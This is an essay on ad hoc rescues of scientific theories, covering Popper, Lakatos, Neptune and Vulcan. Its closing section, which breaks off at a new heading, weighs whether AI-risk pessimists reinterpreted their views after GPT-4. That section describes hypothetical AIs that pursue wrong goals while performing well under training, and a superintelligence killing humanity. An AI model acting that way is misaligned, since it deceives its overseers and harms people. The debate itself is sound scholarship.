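# Ad hoc rescue: saving a theory from refutation with tailored assumptions

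## Why a failed prediction can always be explained away, and what Popper objected to

An ad hoc rescue is a change made to save a theory from a failed prediction, which explains that failure but has no other support or testable consequence. *Ad hoc* is Latin for "to this", and scientists almost always use the phrase as a criticism. Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, built much of his account of scientific method around the danger of such rescues. In arguments about artificial intelligence, people who expect a catastrophe and people who think the technology is oversold now often accuse each other of making them.

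Seventeenth-century plenists held that nature contains no vacuum. But when an experimenter stands a glass tube of mercury in a pool of mercury, a space that looks empty opens at the top of the tube. The plenist Franciscus Linus answered that an invisible material, which he named the funiculus, filled the space and held the mercury up. Robert Boyle replied that Linus had invented it only to avoid admitting a vacuum. *Moving Too Fast* (Scott, 2011) lists the funiculus among clear cases of ad hoc change.

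### Duhem's problem

A theory predicts very little without auxiliary assumptions, which are further claims about instruments, conditions or other causes. Scott points out that to check Newton's law of gravitation against the motion of the Moon, astronomers need the Moon's distance from the Earth and from the Sun. To get those distances, they assume, among other things, that light travels in straight lines.

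A theory T and its auxiliary assumptions, taken together as A, imply that an observation O will occur. If O does not occur, T and A are not both true, but logic does not settle whether T is false, A is false, or both are. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this difficulty famous, and philosophers call it Duhem's problem or, to include the American philosopher W. V. Quine, the Duhem-Quine thesis. In practice, A contains many assumptions. A theory with ten auxiliary assumptions makes eleven claims that could each be true or false, which gives 2,048 combinations. The failed prediction excludes only the combination in which all eleven are true.

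Logic alone therefore never compels anyone to give up T. A defender can always replace A with some A′ that fits what happened, even if A′ is only "something unknown interfered". These replacements differ in how much T and A′ together rule out. Popper called the class of possible observations that would contradict a theory its empirical content, and he thought that Freud's psychoanalysis had none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells an example in which one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dives in to save it. A psychoanalyst can attribute the first man's act to repression and the second's to sublimation, and would have had an explanation ready whatever either man had done.

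### Uranus and Mercury

When Uranus and later Mercury departed from the orbits Newton's theory predicted, nineteenth-century astronomers defended the theory by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on each of them. They were right about the planet affecting Uranus, but the one they proposed for Mercury did not exist.

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but earlier observers had recorded its position 17 times, taking it for a star. Alexis Bouvard, who published tables of its motion in 1821, could not fit the old and new observations to one orbit, even after allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, so he discarded the old ones. Within a few years Uranus was drifting from the positions his tables predicted, and by the mid-1840s the error exceeded two minutes of arc, about a fifteenth of the apparent width of the Moon.

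Astronomers considered several other repairs before they reached the one that worked. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, describes how each failed. Bouvard suspected that the old observations were wrong, but modern ones also came to disagree with the predicted orbit. Some suggested that a comet had struck Uranus around the time of its discovery, but a single impact could not explain an orbit that kept changing. Neither a resisting medium in space nor a massive moon of Uranus fitted the long record of observations. The two remaining possibilities were an unknown planet and a law of gravity that differed at great distances from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier, the Paris astronomer who took up the problem, regarded changing the law as a last resort, according to Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*.

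Le Verrier worked backwards from the drift of Uranus to the position of the body that would cause it. He published a first position on 1 June 1846, which he thought could be off by about ten degrees, and a better one on 31 August, adding that the planet should show a visible disc. His letter reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September. That night Galle read out the positions of stars while a colleague, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, and just after midnight they found an object that was not on the chart. Le Verrier had predicted a longitude of 325°58′, and Krajnović puts Neptune's true longitude that day at 326°57′, so the prediction was off by about one degree.

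Mercury's discrepancy was much smaller. Its perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, shifts by about 5,599 arcseconds a century as seen from the Earth (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Some 5,025 arcseconds come from a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis, and the pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 more. In 1859 Le Verrier found that 38 arcseconds a century remained unexplained, and in 1882 Simon Newcomb used better data to raise the figure to 42.95. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* gives both values, and the modern one is 43.

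Le Verrier proposed another unseen body, this time a planet or a belt of small objects inside Mercury's orbit. In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had seen a black dot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier travelled to question him, believed him, and on 2 January 1860 announced the planet Vulcan, with a calculated orbit of 19 days and 17 hours. Emmanuel Liais, who had been observing the Sun from Brazil at the same time as Lescarbault, with a telescope twice as powerful, had seen nothing. Le Verrier later predicted dates for further crossings, and when Vulcan did not appear he adjusted its orbit.

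Accounts differ on how long the search lasted because it ended in stages. Two American astronomers reported objects near the Sun during the eclipse of July 1878, but their positions did not agree. In 1908, after photographing three eclipses, W. W. Campbell and C. D. Perrine of the Lick Observatory in California declared the observational question closed. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the 43 arcseconds in 1915 without a new planet. Yet Campbell kept looking. In *Search for Intramercurial Bodies* (1923), he and Robert Trumpler reported on photographs their expedition had taken during the eclipse of 21 September 1922 to test Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. They found no planet, and thought they could hardly have missed one brighter than magnitude 9.5, which is far too faint for the naked eye. They accepted that relativity had made such bodies unnecessary,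 but considered the question interesting in itself. Astronomers therefore spent about half a century looking for a planet that would save Newton's account of Mercury, though the search for any planet there lasted over sixty years.

A Vulcan heavy enough to cause the anomalous shift in Mercury's perihelion could not have gone unseen for so long. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) puts the required mass at 1.6 times that of Mercury, which would have made the planet nearly as conspicuous as Mercury. A body with a seventeenth of Mercury's mass would be consistent with a small dot on the Sun, but it would be 27 times too light to cause the shift.

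Some astronomers tried changing T instead of A. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) recounts how Asaph Hall modified Newton's law, in which gravity weakens with the square of the distance. He showed that raising the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would produce Mercury's extra motion. Hall chose this figure to match the one number he wanted to explain, but the change would also affect other planets. For a nearly circular orbit of any size, it adds about a tenth of an arcsecond per revolution. Mercury makes 415 revolutions a century and so gains 43 arcseconds, while the Earth, with 100, would have to gain about 10, which could be checked by measuring its orbit closely enough.

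Neptune and Vulcan were the same kind of assumption when Le Verrier first suggested them. He proposed both solely because a prediction had failed, and both gave observers a place to point a telescope. Scott counts neither as ad hoc. She also argues that a scientist's motive is a poor test, since two people may propose the same hypothesis on the same evidence, one to please a funder and the other because it predicts something further, and their motives make the hypothesis no better or worse. Vulcan was a respectable assumption that turned out to be false. Le Verrier's repeated adjustments of its orbit look more like a rescue, although even these gave observers new dates to look.

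### Popper's rule

Popper published *Logik der Forschung* in 1935 and translated it himself as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). He wanted to distinguish science from other thought by falsifiability, which requires that observations could contradict a scientific theory. Duhem's problem seems to defeat this criterion, because a determined defender can evade any contradiction. Popper raised the objection himself and admitted "the justice of this criticism" (reprinted in Alan Forrester's *Popper vs Conventionalism*, on the blog Conjectures and Refutations). He answered that science differs from other thought because its practitioners decide in advance not to use the evasions that logic allows.

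Popper set out the evasions in *Falsifiability*, the fourth chapter of the book. His opponent there is the conventionalist, who holds that the laws of nature are human conventions. On this view, the laws fix what counts as an accurate clock, for instance, so no clock reading could refute them. Popper thought this position consistent and did not expect to defeat it by argument. He rejected it because it always favours the established theory in a crisis. He called the moves it permits "conventionalist stratagems", named four, and gave a rule against each.

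| Stratagem | Popper's rule |
|---|---|
| Add an auxiliary assumption | Accept it only if it makes the whole system more testable |
| Change a definition | Allow a useful change, but examine the result as a new system |
| Doubt the instruments or the experimenter | Accept a repeatable experiment, or answer it with a counter-experiment |
| Doubt the skill of the theoretician | Ignore promises that someone will derive the right result later |

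The most important rule is that an auxiliary assumption should make the theory forbid more than it did before. Popper's example was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, the principle that no two electrons in an atom can share the same state. The assumption that Neptune existed also satisfies the rule, because Newton's theory with an eighth planet in a stated place could fail in a way that the theory with seven could not. The rule can be applied before anyone has tested an assumption, so a false assumption can satisfy it, as the one about Vulcan did.

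Popper was less strict than his reputation suggests. He did not object to harmless excuses, such as attributing a single unrepeatable measurement to error, and he held that refuting a theory takes a reproducible effect, not just a few stray observations. He also did not treat a rescue as proof that the theory was false. He wrote that scientists who find that someone has saved a system by a stratagem should "test it afresh, and reject it, as circumstances may require".

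In later work Popper spoke of "immunizing" a theory, and by 1974 he was writing that Marxism had "immunized itself" against the refutation of its predictions. Marx's followers had expected capitalism to destroy itself and revolution to come first in the most developed economies. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Popper's complaint, they blamed counter-revolutionaries when neither happened, without specifying which actions had made the difference or what people should now expect. The newer word suits such cases better, because a Marxist can explain away the survival of capitalism without believing that laws of nature are conventions.

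### Objections to Popper's account

Popper was mistaken about his own example of a bad auxiliary assumption. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the travel times of light along two perpendicular arms and found no sign of the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium then thought to carry light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately suggested that a body moving through the ether at speed v shrinks along its line of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. This contraction would exactly cancel the expected difference in travel times. In *Falsifiability* Popper wrote that the hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored the agreement between theory and experiment.

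The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that the contraction hypothesis did have a further testable consequence. If moving bodies shrink in this way and nothing else changes, light takes a time of 2L/(c√(1 − v²/c²)) to go out and back along an arm of length L, whichever way the arm points. With equal arms, like Michelson and Morley's, the two times are equal. With unequal arms they differ by an amount that depends on v, so the difference should change as the Earth's rotation and orbit alter its speed through the ether. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had carried out that experiment in 1932 and found no such variation. The contraction hypothesis, taken alone, was therefore testable and false. Popper conceded the mistake in a footnote to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* and made a weaker claim instead, that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special relativity and so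 illustrates degrees of ad hocness. His mistake shows that even a competent critic can call an assumption ad hoc because he sees no further consequence, when there is one.

In 1976 Grünbaum returned with a more general attack, on the notion of content itself. Worrall (2003) sets it out in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, using the Neptune case. Popper needs T with A′ (eight planets) to have more content than T with A (seven planets). The natural test is whether the new system forbids everything the old one does, and more. It fails because A and A′ contradict each other: the old system forbids an eighth planet, which the new one requires. Counting the forbidden observations does not help, since both systems forbid infinitely many. Popper also proposed measuring content as one minus a theory's probability, but he held that every universal theory has probability zero, which gives them all the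 same maximal content. Worrall accepts that these objections destroy Popper's definitions, but he thinks the intuition behind the definitions is sound and deserves a better analysis. He adds that Popper usually neglected a further requirement, that some of the new predictions should come true, which Imre Lakatos later built into his own test. In practice people can often agree that a change gave them something new to check, even though they have no formula for measuring content.

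In *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* (1989), Gregory Bamford doubts that the idea is worth saving. He argues that Popper used "ad hoc" for several different faults. Sometimes Popper meant that the hypothesis could not be tested independently of the failure it was brought in to explain. Sometimes he meant that the explanation was circular, as it is if the only evidence for the funiculus is the mercury it is supposed to hold up. Sometimes he meant that the change had reduced the theory's empirical content. Bamford agrees that circularity is a fault, but thinks critics would do better to call it circularity. He does not count loss of content as a fault. This seems right at least when someone withdraws a false claim. The resulting theory forbids less and may be nearer the truth, but Popper's rule, read strictly, would count the change against it.

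Bamford also objects to the word "rescue" in the case of Uranus. Popper held that the planet's drift refuted Newton's law on the face of it, and that astronomers then avoided the refutation. Bamford replies that the drift would have refuted the law on the face of it only if astronomers had had good reason to think that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They had no such reason, because they knew almost nothing about the region beyond it. They had assumed for convenience that the known bodies were the only ones, and since nobody had much reason to believe this, it was sensible to drop that assumption first.

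### How blame divides

Probability theory makes Bamford's point exact. Suppose that T has a probability of 0.6 before the test and is independent of A. The observation E is impossible if T and A are both true, and has a probability of 0.5 in every other case. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, observing E reduces the probability that both are true to zero and scales up the probabilities of the other three cases until they add to one.

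| Case | Before E, if P(A) = 0.9 | After E | Before E, if P(A) = 0.5 | After E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| T false, A true | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

When P(A) was 0.9 beforehand, the failed prediction cuts the probability of T from 0.6 to 0.13, which is close to a refutation, and leaves A at 0.78. When P(A) was 0.5, T falls only to 0.43, a moderate setback, and A drops to 0.29. With these numbers, E multiplies the probability that T is false and the probability that A is false by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. It stays at four to one when P(A) starts at 0.9, and at four to five when P(A) starts at 0.5. So it is reasonable to blame the auxiliary assumption when there was already reason to doubt it.

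The 0.43 is the probability that T is true and something in A is false. It doesn't support any particular replacement for A, so Le Verrier still had to find the planet he proposed.

The result also depends on how well a false A would explain what happened. If P(A) stays at 0.5 but E has a probability of only 0.05 when T is true and A is false, because few of the ways A could fail would produce that observation, the probability of T falls to 0.07. Mercury's case was closer to this than Uranus's. An unseen planet beyond Uranus could easily be large enough to disturb it. Inside Mercury's orbit there was room for small bodies that nobody had noticed, but they would not have moved the perihelion by 43 arcseconds. Heinrich Schwabe, a German amateur who watched the Sun on every clear day from 1826 to 1843 looking for a planet crossing it, had never seen a large one.

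## Lakatos's test, and when an added assumption is legitimate

Despite the trouble with Mercury, astronomers kept Newton's theory until Einstein offered a better one. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, thought scientists are often right to keep a theory in this way. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he argued that a failed prediction is no reason to abandon a theory when nobody has a better one.

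Lakatos pointed out that every theory conflicts with some known observations from the day it appears, so scientists who dropped each theory at its first anomaly would have none left. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a 1973 BBC radio talk, he gave the example of the Moon, whose motion Newton could not properly explain when he published his theory. Newton's calculation gave only about half the speed at which the Moon's orbit slowly turns. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut proposed altering the law of gravity to make up the difference, but two years later he found that a more careful calculation gave the right figure with the law unchanged. Popper's rule was to ignore promises that someone would derive the right result later, but in this case Clairaut did derive it.

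### Research programmes

Lakatos judged a series of theories, each a revision of the one before, and called the series a research programme. Its hard core consists of the claims its followers will not give up, which for Newtonians were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, followers instead revise the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions around the core, such as the number of planets or how the atmosphere bends light. A programme also has a heuristic, a problem-solving plan that suggests in advance how to build and improve the belt.

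Newton's work on the planets shows what a heuristic is. He began with a single planet, treated as a point, going around a fixed Sun. His third law rules this out, because the planet must also pull on the Sun, so he next let both move around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, replaced the points with solid balls, set the balls spinning, and let the planets pull on one another. Newton must have known that the early versions were false, and he made the first changes for theoretical reasons, before any awkward observation required them. Scientists with such a plan can reasonably leave an anomaly for later, because they know roughly which improvement might deal with it.

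Lakatos said that followers make the hard core irrefutable by their own decision. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, agrees with the philosopher Alan Musgrave that Newtonians made no such decision. Some, including Clairaut and Asaph Hall, suggested changing the law of gravitation. Allan thinks the rest were reluctant because the inverse-square law made geometrical sense and an altered law would not have. An influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. Having such reasons makes a core easier to defend than a decree would, and critics can ask what the reasons are.

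### When a revision counts as progress

Lakatos set two conditions for progress. Each revision must predict something novel, which earlier theories gave no reason to expect or even ruled out, and observation must confirm such predictions at least now and then. He called a programme progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if its revisions only accommodate known facts. Anyone can check the first condition at once by working out what the revised theory implies, but checking the second may take decades.

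In his lectures Lakatos used the example of an imaginary planet that strays slightly from its predicted path. A Newtonian astronomer proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on it, and builds a larger telescope to look for it. When the telescope shows nothing, the astronomer suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the small planet, and sends up a satellite to detect the dust. If the satellite finds none, the astronomer questions the theory behind its instruments. Each step adds something new to look for, so each meets the first condition. Lakatos counted the sequence as a success if some of the searches found what the astronomer had predicted. If none ever did, the astronomer would be in the same position as Le Verrier with Vulcan.

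Lakatos was more lenient than Popper in one way. He would let a Newtonian say the law holds for all bodies except seventeen anomalous ones, provided the new version explained some earlier anomalies and scientists kept treating the seventeen as real problems. On this view, a defender who openly lists a failure as unsolved is in a better position than one who explains it away with an empty assumption.

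The emphasis on novelty needs a defence. John Stuart Mill complained in 1843 that people gave a theory extra credit for predicting facts that it would have explained equally well afterwards. One answer is that someone who adjusts a theory to fit a known figure could have fitted a different one just as easily. Hall could have chosen an exponent to match 20 arcseconds a century, or 60. Einstein had no such number to adjust, and his theory still gave 43. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed in 1973 that a fact should count as novel if nobody used it in building the theory. By that standard Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's theory, although astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than fifty years.

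By 1970 Lakatos was using "ad hoc" for three different faults.

| Fault in the change | Lakatos's example |
|---|---|
| It predicts nothing new | Galileo's theory that bodies on Earth naturally move in circles |
| It makes new predictions, but observation confirms none of them | The 1924 theory of Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater, in which atoms conserve energy only on average |
| It does not follow from the programme's heuristic, even if its new predictions come true | Max Planck's formula of 1900 for the radiation from hot bodies |

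Vulcan was ad hoc by this list, since it led to new predictions and all of them failed. But that fault can be seen only in hindsight, and it is not what people usually mean when they accuse someone of dodging the evidence. Fitting a formula to data is not enough reason to dismiss it either. Planck found his formula by fitting a curve to measurements, and his attempt to explain why it worked was the beginning of quantum theory.

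### Halley's comet and Marxism

Lakatos's favourite contrast was between Newtonian astronomy and Marxism. In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to argue that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single body, and predicted its return in 1758. Clairaut, with Joseph Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, then calculated how long the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay the return. In November 1758 he announced that the comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. Johann Palitzsch sighted it on 25 December, and it passed closest to the Sun on 13 March 1759.

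In the radio talk, Lakatos said that Halley had calculated the comet's return to the minute, which nobody did. The real history supports his argument at least as well. Clairaut revised the prediction by adding assumptions about the pull of the planets before anyone had seen the comet, so the prediction could still have failed.

Lakatos said that Marxists had also begun with bold predictions. Besides predicting where revolution would come first, they predicted that the working class would become steadily poorer and that socialist countries would have neither revolutions nor conflicts of interest with one another. When living standards rose instead, they explained the rise with a theory of imperialism. They also explained the revolution in backward Russia, the uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956, and the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China. Lakatos claimed that they devised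 all of these explanations after the events, and that Marxism had never successfully predicted a surprising new fact.

Lakatos had a personal interest in this verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he wanted a criterion that would put Soviet Marxism outside science. He had helped to set up Hungary's Stalinist regime and had later been a prisoner in one of its camps. His verdict may still be right, but he gave the subject only a few sentences, and at least one of his examples is doubtful. Leon Trotsky had argued in 1906 that workers might take power in backward Russia before they did in more advanced countries. This was a minority view among Marxists, but it came eleven years before the revolution it was supposed to explain away. To show that a programme is degenerating, a critic has to check when its followers first stated each assumption and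 whether anything else followed from it.

### Two objections

William Prout's theory shows how hard it can be to tell when a programme is finished. In 1815 Prout suggested that all atomic weights are whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen. Chlorine, at about 35.5, was an obvious exception, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the theory had no foundation. Its defenders replied that chemists had not yet purified their samples properly. In the 1880s William Crookes proposed specific new ways to separate the elements further, but his ideas turned out to be false. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school found that atoms of one element can differ in weight and still behave identically in chemical reactions. About three-quarters of the atoms in ordinary chlorine have weight 35 and one-quarter have weight 37, which gives an average of 35.5. Lakatos concluded that there had never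 been any reason to eliminate Prout's programme, though an observer in 1890 would have seen its defenders make much the same excuse for seventy-five years.

Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian-born philosopher and a friend of Lakatos, turned this difficulty into an objection in 1970. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover, so Lakatos's test can never show that scientists should abandon it unless the test includes a time limit. But if scientists may wait a while, they can always ask why they should not wait a little longer. Feyerabend concluded that the standards were only "a verbal ornament".

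In the LSE talk, Lakatos answered, without mentioning Feyerabend, that people may honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as they keep its record public. He thereby conceded that his test can't determine when to abandon a programme. Supporters must still admit which predictions failed and which assumptions they added afterwards, so that other people can use the record to decide what to work on or whom to believe. A chemist in 1890 could reasonably keep trying to purify chlorine, while a colleague could just as reasonably not count on his success.

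A second objection is that a defender can fake progress by tacking an unrelated truth onto an empty assumption. Suppose Franciscus Linus had said that the funiculus holds up the mercury and that there would be an eclipse of the Sun on a certain date. The combined theory makes a new prediction that comes true, but the eclipse is no evidence for the funiculus. Lakatos admitted that his two conditions did not exclude such cases, so he also required a revision to follow from the programme's heuristic. This requirement excludes the eclipse claim, which would not follow from a theory about vacuums.

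This remedy is only as clear as the heuristic. Allan points out that historians can identify a programme's core and heuristic only in retrospect and lack firm rules for doing so. In crude cases, a simpler check is to delete the suspect assumption and see whether the new prediction still follows. The eclipse prediction still follows without the funiculus, but without the assumption of Neptune, nobody had a reason to expect a planet where Galle found one.

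### Support that comes later

Jarrett Leplin, in 1975, looked at what supports an assumption. Friederich, Harlander and Karaca (2013), in *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism*, regard his account as the most refined available. Its central condition is that the experimental result that prompted an ad hoc assumption is also its only support. No other result counts as evidence for it, it has no other use in the theory, and there is no independent theoretical reason to believe it. Leplin added four more conditions:

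- The assumption removes a conflict between the theory and an experiment.
- It is consistent with accepted theory and with the essentials of the theory it is meant to save.
- There are not yet sufficient grounds for calling it either true or false.
- The theory has other, related problems, which together suggest that it needs replacing with something more fundamental.

Under the central condition, a testable assumption can still count as ad hoc until someone tests it. The assumption that Neptune existed would have counted as ad hoc in the summer of 1846, before anyone had identified the planet. Used this way, "ad hoc" describes the state of the evidence and is hardly a criticism.

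Adolf Grünbaum likewise held that an assumption can stop being ad hoc if scientists find a way to test it that wasn't available when it was proposed. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, later called the neutrino, to carry off the energy that seemed to disappear when some radioactive nuclei emitted electrons. As late as 1936 Paul Dirac made fun of it as an unobservable particle invented to save the conservation of energy. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956, and nobody now calls it ad hoc.

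Physicists still disagreed in this century about whether the Higgs mechanism was ad hoc. Steven Weinberg built it into the theory of elementary particles in 1967 to account for their masses. Because it also predicted a new particle, it was never ad hoc in Popper's sense. It did not strictly meet Leplin's conditions either, since physicists already knew about the masses and no new experiment had contradicted an established theory. Several physicists still called it ad hoc, partly because no other evidence supported it. Two teams at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, removed that objection on 4 July 2012 when they announced a matching particle. Other objections remained, such as that physicists have to take thirteen numbers from experiment to describe the masses of quarks and leptons.

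That same year Christopher Hunt argued that if new data can make an ad hoc hypothesis respectable, the term "ad hoc" means nothing. Friederich and colleagues disagree, and they seem to be right, because the term describes how much support an assumption has, and new data can change that.

### Excuses without limits

Philosophers disagree about many of the standard examples from physics, so Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, starts with cases that almost everyone finds suspicious. Some parapsychologists, who study alleged psychic powers, explain failed experiments by supposing that skeptical observers give off a negative influence that cancels the effect. Boudry asks whether anything limits the use of such an assumption. Nothing limits this one, because an experimenter can nearly always find someone in the room who had doubts. Boudry also asks whether people ignore the assumption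 when the results are favourable. A parapsychologist who gets a good result does not usually check whether a skeptic was present, although a skeptic's presence should have made the experiment fail.

An example shows how much this selective use can matter. Suppose a psychic with no powers takes 100 tests, each with an even chance of success, and passes 50. Skeptics watch 60 of the tests, and the psychic passes 30 of those and fails 30.

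| How the experimenter uses the excuse | Successes | Tests counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Only for failures that a skeptic watched | 50 | 70 | 71% |
| For every test that a skeptic watched | 20 | 40 | 50% |

The apparent power comes entirely from applying the excuse to the failures alone.

Boudry adds that the results these excuses are meant to explain are exactly what one would expect if the earlier successes had come from fraud or careless methods, since skeptics tend to insist on strict controls. Parapsychologists could separate the two explanations by saying beforehand who counts as a skeptic and then having believers run the tests under equally strict controls. The powers should return if skeptics are the problem, but not if fraud or carelessness was. Stated this way, the assumption about skeptics might well be false, but it would no longer be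 ad hoc.

Sometimes the excuse for a failure is built into the theory. Boudry describes healers who judge whether they performed a ritual correctly partly by whether the patient recovers, so they will never discover a correctly performed ritual that failed.

Boudry agrees with Scott that wanting to save a theory does not make a repair wrong. He still treats the desire as a warning sign, because someone desperate to keep a theory is more likely to settle for a biased repair. If nobody can find a good reason for the repair, the desire to save the theory is also the most plausible explanation of why anyone proposed it.

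### Four questions for any repair

These accounts disagree about what "ad hoc" means, but they suggest four questions that anyone can put to a repair.

1. **Does it predict anything else?** The further prediction has to depend on the new assumption, so a truth that someone has merely tacked on does not count.
2. **Was it stated, or likely, before the failure?** Someone who wrote the assumption down beforehand cannot have invented it to explain the result. If nobody did, there may still have been good reason to expect it.
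3. **What limits its use?** There should be some result that the defender could not explain in the same way.
4. **Is it applied when it hurts the theory as well as when it helps?** If a faulty instrument excuses the bad results, the good results from that instrument have to go too.

A strong answer to one question can make up for a weak answer to another. A chemist who blames an odd reading on a thermometer that has been unreliable before predicts almost nothing new, but the explanation is reasonable because the thermometer was already likely to be faulty. An assumption that nobody had thought of before the failure needs a better answer to the first question. The fourth question usually takes several cases to settle, including some in which the theory appeared to succeed.

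## The charge that AI-risk pessimists reinterpret their theory after each surprise

AI-risk pessimists think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Critics who accuse them of ad hoc rescues usually mean Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies cannot predict from an AI's training what it will want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to want something incompatible with human survival and to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing it.

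In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about existing systems, rather than demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof. They say the pair's book gives no testable answer. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee the rise of language models, which learn by predicting text, and did not expect such capable models to be easy to make friendly. Yet the two have maintained that their theories "were always compatible with the new evidence". Barnett and colleagues leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had made them too vague to begin with. Only reinterpretation would be an ad hoc rescue, because a claim that was vague from the start had little empirical content to lose.

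The three critics run an AI company, Mechanize, and they open their essay by complaining that people accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They therefore have a stake in whether the pessimists reinterpreted their theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. Old texts are better evidence on that question than either side's motives.

### GPT-4 and human values

Matthew Barnett had made a more specific version of the charge in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. He argued that the model should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful, because it had eased a problem they used to call hard.

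In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. Someone asks it to move their mother away from the centre of a burning building, and it throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. The wish left out her health and many other things the person cared about. Soares wrote in a 2016 paper that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk he used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

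MIRI called the difficulty value identification, which means showing an AI which outcomes are good and which are bad. Barnett said that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. Users could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer, and it usually did what they meant even when they worded their requests loosely. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

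Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that the hard part had always been to make an AI care about human values. Yudkowsky said he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. MIRI's earlier publications are good evidence for this. In the 2017 version of its technical agenda, MIRI warned that it would not be enough for an AI to be able to work out its makers' goals, since "the system must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them". MIRI compared this to the way people know that sex evolved for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

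But the same researchers had described a second difficulty. In his 2017 talk, Soares said the critical work was to design a process by which an AI learns values and to ensure that its decisions follow from them. GPT-4 provides different evidence about each thing a developer would need.

| What a developer needs | What MIRI researchers thought before 2023 | What GPT-4 changed |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that understands what people value | Easy for a superintelligence | It came earlier than they expected |
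| A usable statement of what people value | Hard | Much easier for ordinary requests |
| An AI that acts on those values even when it could overpower people | Hard | Very little, since GPT-4 had no such power |

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science. He said this had changed some of their views but denied that it made the main problem much easier. MIRI's reply therefore does well on the second of the four questions for any repair, which is whether someone stated it before the failure. The word "always" is still too strong, because the reply omits a difficulty that MIRI had also emphasised and that turned out to be smaller than it looked.

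The dispute continues partly because "human values" has two meanings. It can mean the judgements people give when asked, which GPT-4 can reproduce fairly well. Yudkowsky often meant what people would want if they knew more and had thought much longer. In 2008 he described the real problem as "transmitting category boundaries, like 'good', that can't be fully delineated in any training data", because the future will contain cases nobody has imagined. GPT-4's ability to reproduce ordinary judgements hardly tests that claim. Each side can therefore quote old texts that seem to settle the matter.

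Barnett had a good answer to this. Around 2015, MIRI's researchers were also discussing AIs with limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. Such an AI would need only an ordinary person's sense of what counts as an acceptable result. MIRI still wrote that limiting the task might reduce the problem only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". GPT-4 could not cure cancer, but its grasp of everyday instructions is some evidence that recognizing acceptable results was easier than MIRI thought.

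Bensinger also argued that caring should be harder to produce than understanding. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, so training tends to correct them. An AI with the wrong goals may do just as well at every task, provided it sees that good performance serves those goals. Critics replied that developers can penalise bad conduct in training just as they penalise wrong answers. If Bensinger is right, as models improve they should keep getting better at describing good conduct, while their own conduct improves less where nobody can check it. If his critics are right, the two should improve together. The repair therefore has a further consequence that can be tested, which satisfies the first question.

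### Predicting the end but not the path

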